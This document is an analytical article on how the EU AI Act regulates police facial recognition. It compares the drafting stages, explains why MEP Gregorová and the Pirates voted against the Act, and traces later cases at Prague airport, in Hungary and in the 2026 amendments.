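The Act classes post-remote biometric identification as high-risk rather than banning it, so suppliers must meet technical requirements, and Article 26(10) adds rules for police. To search for a person suspected or convicted of a crime, police need authorisation from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They may request it up to 48 hours after starting. The Article sets no list of offences or minimum sentence, so a search for a shoplifter can qualify. Police may not use the technology in an untargeted way, with no link to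 a crime, criminal proceedings, a threat of a crime or a specific missing person.

The most important exception lets police make the "initial identification of a potential suspect" without authorisation if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Running a still of an unknown thief through the police database is an initial identification, and such searches probably make up most facial recognition in European policing. The Parliament had wanted a judge to approve every one of them.

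In January 2024, Svenja Hahn, the liberals' negotiator, objected to the full text the Council had drawn up on 22 December. Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker* reports her complaint that the December deal had required court approval and a strictly defined list of crimes, but the text let police use retrospective recognition without going to court. She called this an "attack on civil rights". The talks were closed, so outsiders cannot check what the negotiators had agreed orally. Her complaint is partly right about the adopted text. Police can search for suspects in any crime and don't need court approval for the initial identification, but they do need authorisation for later searches for a known suspect.

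Other safeguards are weaker than they seem. The Commission had proposed that two people confirm every match before anyone acts on it. The final Act keeps that rule but lets national law exempt the police where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. EDRi argues that police may not use post RBI until their country has adapted its laws to the Act. Article 26(10) does not set that condition, though the rules on live use do. EU data protection law separately requires police to have a legal basis for processing biometric data.

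The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, but the obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that on 16 June 2026 the Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them. Those obligations include Article 26, so the delay very likely covers the post RBI rules too.

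### National security and private companies

Neither set of rules applies to AI systems used exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, whoever operates them. An intelligence service, or a company working for it, could run live recognition in a station without meeting any of the conditions above. If police later used the same cameras to look for a burglar, the Act would apply to that use. This limit is weak because governments decide in the first instance what counts as national security, and the public may never learn that a system exists.

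Companies fall outside the ban because the Act leaves their use of RBI to the GDPR, as the Commission's draft did. Article 5(1)(h) mentions only law enforcement, so EDRi's guide overstates the ban when it claims that the Act already prohibits RBI by anyone other than the police.

### One robbery under four versions

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
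|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live RBI by police | Banned, with three exceptions | Banned, with wider exceptions | Banned | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Offences that justify a live search | 32 kinds, maximum sentence at least 3 years | The same, plus national additions of at least 5 years | None | 16 kinds, maximum sentence at least 4 years |
| Urgent live use | Ask a judge during or after | Ask during use | Banned | Ask within 24 hours |
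| Post RBI by police | Allowed without a judge | Allowed without a judge | Listed serious crimes, judge's approval first | Any crime; approval within 48 hours, except for first identification |
| RBI by companies | Not banned | Not banned | Banned | Not banned; GDPR applies |
| National security | No explicit exclusion | Excluded | No explicit exclusion | Excluded |

Suppose a man with a knife robs a kiosk in a railway station. A camera records his face, and the police think he will come back. Armed robbery carries a long sentence in their country, which has also passed any necessary laws.

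Under the Commission's draft, a judge could have let the police scan everyone entering the station to find him, because armed robbery is on the arrest warrant list. The police could have searched recorded footage without asking a judge. The Council's text would have allowed the same. It would also have let the country add ordinary robbery to its list, which would have covered an unarmed robber, and let the police ask to scan the crowd for a customer who saw the crime.

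Under the Parliament's text, the police could not have scanned the station live at all. Nor could they have run the kiosk's recording through facial recognition software unless the man belonged to an organised gang, since the treaty article does not list robbery. Officers would have had to watch the footage themselves or publish his picture. Supporters of the ban rarely spelled out these consequences.

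Under the final Act, the police can run the still from the kiosk through their database without asking anyone. If that produces a name and they want to use software to trace the man through last week's recordings from the station, they need authorisation within 48 hours. To look for him with live cameras, they need an impact assessment and a judge's approval limited to that station and a set period. If he were suspected of pickpocketing instead, the live search would be illegal, but the police could still do both searches of recorded material.

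## Why did Gregorová vote against the final Act, and what has happened since?

Gregorová voted against the AI Act on 13 March 2024. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2024) lists her among six Greens/EFA members who did so. The others were her three fellow Pirates, Patrick Breyer, Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa, and two French Greens, Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême. Fifty-eight members of the group voted in favour and none abstained.

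Members who disliked live facial recognition voted in different ways on the Act, so a member's vote on the whole law is not a reliable sign of what they thought about this part of it. Members of The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against. Svenja Hahn, who had complained in January about the rules on recorded footage, abstained along with five other Germans in her group. Birgit Sippel, who had said that even an error-free system would be unacceptable to her, voted for the Act.

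Gregorová seems to have published no explanation of her vote, and neither of the Pirates' two press releases on the final text quotes her, so the party's statements are the only guide to her reasons. They probably reflect her reasons well, since she welcomed the Act in June 2023, when it contained the full ban, and rejected it once the ban was gone.

### The Pirates' reasons

The Pirates announced their opposition a month before the vote, on the day the IMCO and LIBE committees approved the negotiated text. According to the European Pirate Party's *Pirates don't support flawed AI Act* (2024), the text would let member states introduce biometric mass surveillance with flawed technology.

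Kolaja and Breyer reached that conclusion in different ways. Kolaja liked the ban on social scoring and the rules he had helped to write on e-proctoring, software that watches students during online exams and can wrongly accuse them of cheating. But he thought the governments had "crippled" the law, and in Breyer's press release for the March vote he concluded that "the negatives outweigh the positives". Breyer refused to weigh surveillance against anything else. He called the defence of democracy against it "not negotiable", and said that Parliament had set out to ban biometric mass surveillance and was "legitimising it" instead. Better terms elsewhere in the Act might have won Kolaja's vote, but would not have won Breyer's. Gregorová's mild comments of 2021 and 2023 sound closer to Kolaja's view, though that is a guess.

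Breyer also listed technologies that he said governments could still use. He was right that police may use software that is supposed to detect lies from people's faces, and may search recordings for people suspected of petty offences. But he also listed racial classification, which the Act largely bans.

The Act's text on recorded footage was unclear even to at least one of the governments that had negotiated it. In Council of the European Union papers from 2024, one delegation asked how a "targeted search" for a suspect, which needs authorisation, differs from the "initial identification" of a potential suspect, which does not. It suggested asking the Council's lawyers.

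### Six thousand wanted people

Breyer's most specific argument, made in February, was that more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for offences listed in the Act, and that governments could use this to put any public space in Europe under permanent surveillance. He seems to have reasoned that police may use live recognition to find a person suspected of a listed offence, and that because thousands of such people are always at large and could be anywhere, police would always have a reason to scan everyone.

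The Act does not support that last step, because a judge has to limit each use to what is strictly necessary. That a fugitive is somewhere in Europe is no reason to expect him in a particular square. If the 6,000 were spread evenly among the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants, there would be one for every 75,000 people, and a station with 50,000 different visitors a day would have, on average, fewer than one of them among its visitors each day. To show that scanning the station was strictly necessary, police would need some sign that a wanted person was likely to come.

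The argument is stronger for places that fugitives are likely to pass through, such as airports. The Act sets no maximum length for an authorisation and no maximum size for a watchlist, and police may apply again when an authorisation runs out. A lenient judge could therefore allow a long watchlist at a busy airport for months at a time. Breyer overstated his case when he wrote of "any public space", but he found a real weakness.

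### Why most Greens voted for the Act

The group's negotiators did not claim to have won on facial recognition. In the Greens/EFA press release after the vote, Sergey Lagodinsky conceded that the protections "could have been more robust" but said the group had substantially improved the Commission's proposal. He pointed to the bans on emotion recognition for students and employees and on some kinds of predictive policing, in which software forecasts who will commit a crime. Some users of AI would also have to assess its effect on fundamental rights.

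Kim van Sparrentak stressed issues unrelated to cameras. Developers of the largest AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, would have to test them and disclose more about how they were trained. She also recalled the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud.

The Pirates compared the deal with Parliament's text of June 2023, which the governments had refused to accept, while Lagodinsky compared it with the Commission's draft. For a member voting in March 2024, the more useful comparison was with having no Act, which would have left police bound only by the general rules on data protection and fundamental rights.

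On that comparison, the majority had the better argument, unless the Act itself encouraged governments to use a technology they would not otherwise have used. The Pirates' four votes also made no difference to the outcome, which was 523 to 46, so they could object to the exceptions without endangering the bans they liked.

### Does the Act authorise live recognition or limit it?

The Pirates believed the Act would indeed encourage governments. Kolaja said it "explicitly legalises" a tool it should have banned. In Reclaim Your Face's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024), Ella Jakubowska was slightly more careful, calling the Act a step towards legalising live recognition, which no EU country had until then explicitly allowed.

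Kolaja was legally wrong, because a country that passes no law allowing the exceptions keeps the full ban. EDRi points out that countries can also extend the ban to companies and to public bodies other than the police. However, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only if every element of the definition is present, and a use that lacks one of them falls under the rules for high-risk systems.

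But a law can also make a practice respectable. A minister who wants live recognition no longer has to invent the conditions and defend them, but can copy the permitted purposes and the procedure from an EU regulation and say that Parliament approved them. Breyer's word "legitimise" describes this effect better than "legalise". In *EU Parliament votes on AI Act* (2024), Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch concluded that member states would have to close the loopholes themselves.

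Which effect is stronger depends on what the police were doing before. The Act may encourage police who did not use live recognition to start, but it should restrain, at least at first, those who already used it without a clear legal basis. Police in Gregorová's own country were already using it this way.

### Prague airport

Czech police ran live facial recognition at Prague's Václav Havel Airport from 2018. EDRi's *Czech police forced to turn off facial recognition cameras* describes how the system compared travellers' faces with a database of wanted and missing people. In 2021 the digital rights group IuRe objected that no Czech law specifically permitted this. It later complained to the data protection authority, whose inspection took almost four years and found that the police had broken the law.

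The AI Act's ban began to apply on 2 February 2025. The government had been planning for more cameras until shortly before then. The Czech State Security Council's resolution *Usnesení Bezpečnostní rady státu ze dne 7. ledna 2025 č. 8* (2025) takes note of a project to extend the airport's face detection system. The police kept the existing system running without a judge's approval until they switched it off in August.

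EDRi credits the AI Act with the shutdown of Prague airport's facial recognition system. Biometric Update's *Czechia turns off Prague airport facial recognition system amid legal violations* puts more weight on the data protection authority's finding, so the Act may not be the only cause. Still, the system had run for seven years under the older rules and was switched off within months of the new ban.

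The shutdown was meant to be temporary. In December 2025 the system's operator asked the High Court in Prague for permission to use it, and the court agreed before the end of the year. According to danovky.cz's *Face recognition at airports gets green light from High Court*, this was the first time anyone had applied Article 5 in practice.

According to epravo.cz's *Povolení kamerového systému s identifikací osob na letišti* (2026), the permit covers two parts of the airport. In the area past security or border control, the system uses fixed cameras and those in the automatic passport gates. In the public area, which includes the arrivals and departures halls, the system may identify people only in selected places.

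The court accepted that the cameras interfere with privacy, but it found a pressing public interest in spotting dangerous people early, including suspects who travel on altered documents. It thought that more physical checks would intrude further on travellers, and that ordinary cameras and border controls could not do the same job. It also relied on the system's limits: the cameras stand at busy points and do not cover resting or shopping areas, the system has no internet connection, and trained staff must check every match.

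The court's reasoning is weakest in its claim that the system detects particular people and doesn't recognise everyone. The software does detect the particular people the police are looking for, but to find them it has to make a template of every traveller in view, which Gregorová's letters had specifically objected to.

The system may also keep the data for a long time. *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic* by Trojánek, an IuRe campaigner, explains that an earlier government bill would have kept data on unrecognised airport visitors for 30 days, down from 90. Expats.cz's *AI facial recognition cleared to return to Prague airport under strict limits* (2026) reports a 90-day retention period for the system the court approved. The two figures may refer to different data, but both are far longer than the few seconds that would make live scanning easier to accept.

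The ruling also bears on Breyer's argument about arrest warrants. He had imagined a watchlist of thousands of names, and the one used here is a police database. Expats.cz reports that the permit may last up to 12 months, while epravo.cz writes that the actual length is secret, partly to protect the work of the intelligence services. In *Authorization of Biometric Identification CCTV Systems at Prague Airport*, Pitterlingová adds that the operator may apply for a new permit if the system proves effective. Such a permit allows far more than a short search for an abducted child, and it is hard to reconcile with the rule that a judge must approve "each use".

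Breyer had predicted permanent surveillance of any public space, but the permit covers chosen spots in one airport, and the court must review the results before renewing it. Jan Vobořil of IuRe thinks the airport rules will very likely spread to other places, and the Czech interior ministry originally wanted a law that was not limited to airports. IuRe also objected that the government's bill would have let a court approve "predefined categories of persons", which could cover almost anyone.

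Courts in other countries may interpret the Act more strictly. The Commission's guidelines on the banned practices are not binding, and Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes that the Court of Justice of the EU decides the final interpretation. In February 2026 the Prague system was still off, but the police were preparing to restart it. A 12-month permit that began with the ruling would expire at the end of 2026.

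### Hungary's law on minor offences

Breyer had named Hungary among the illiberal governments that the Act would fail to restrain. In 2025 Hungary changed its law so that police could use facial recognition even for minor offences, including attending a banned assembly such as that year's Budapest Pride. AlgorithmWatch argued that using it live on the march would break EU law, because the AI Act has no exception for misdemeanours.

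AlgorithmWatch was right about the Act. Marching in a banned parade is not among the 16 kinds of offence that justify a live search, and a misdemeanour cannot carry the required four-year maximum sentence. The Act therefore barred the Hungarian government from scanning the marchers live, contrary to what Breyer had predicted. When AlgorithmWatch and other groups petitioned the Commission to act, they could cite a specific ban. Without the AI Act, they would have had to rely on more general rules.

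However, the ban did not deter Hungary from changing its law, and it could protect the marchers only if the police obeyed it or someone enforced it in time. AlgorithmWatch's warning is good evidence of what Hungarian law allowed, but it was issued three days before the march, so it cannot show what the police did that day.

The marchers had much less protection against ordinary recording. Police could film the crowd and identify people later, and the AI Act's rules on recorded footage did not yet apply. Even when they do, they will cover any crime, so a government and its courts could still argue over whether a minor offence counts. For someone deciding whether to join a banned march, being identified a week later is little different from being identified that afternoon.

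### Gregorová's later question and the 2026 amendments

The European election of June 2024 left Gregorová as the only Pirate in the Parliament. That November she and 16 other members sent the Commission a written question about facial recognition outside schools, *Clarification of Article 5 of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues, 2024). Six Slovak liberals are listed first and Gregorová last, so she most likely supported a text that others had written. Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak, who had voted for the Act, also signed, as did Hahn, who had abstained. Once the Act was law, all of them had an interest in a strict reading of it.

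The members asked whether the ban covers cameras outside a school that identify both passers-by and people going in. They also asked how the Commission would stop governments from using national security to get around the safeguards, and whether national security could justify a system that looks for people "behaving unusually or suspiciously" near schools.

Under the Act, a street is a publicly accessible space even if most of the people on it are pupils, so police could not identify them live without meeting all the conditions. Software that only looks for odd behaviour falls outside the ban because it doesn't identify anyone. In June 2023 Parliament narrowly voted against prohibiting such software. The question about national security was the hardest, because the Act excludes national security and governments are the first to decide what the term means.

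Three months later, the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines recognise the risk of a chilling effect, as the April 2021 letter that Gregorová signed had done. She seems to have said nothing publicly about the Prague cameras or the Hungarian law in 2025 or 2026, although by then she was a substitute member of the civil liberties committee.

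The June 2026 amendments apparently did not change the ban on live recognition. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* lists the main changes as the delay to some obligations, a ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures or create child sexual abuse material, and simpler rules for machinery. It does not mention biometric identification.

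The delay matters more for recorded footage, since it very likely postpones the rules on retrospective searches. Czech police already run such searches on a database of about 20 million identity card and passport photographs. They say its uses include identifying the dead, and IuRe warns that they could also use it on demonstrators. Until the postponed rules apply, the AI Act will not require police to ask a court before tracing a known suspect through recordings.

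Gregorová did not vote against the amendments, since none of the 21 Czech members did. Seventeen voted in favour, two abstained and two did not vote, but these totals don't show which she did. In her political group, 35 members voted for the amendments, two voted against and nine abstained.
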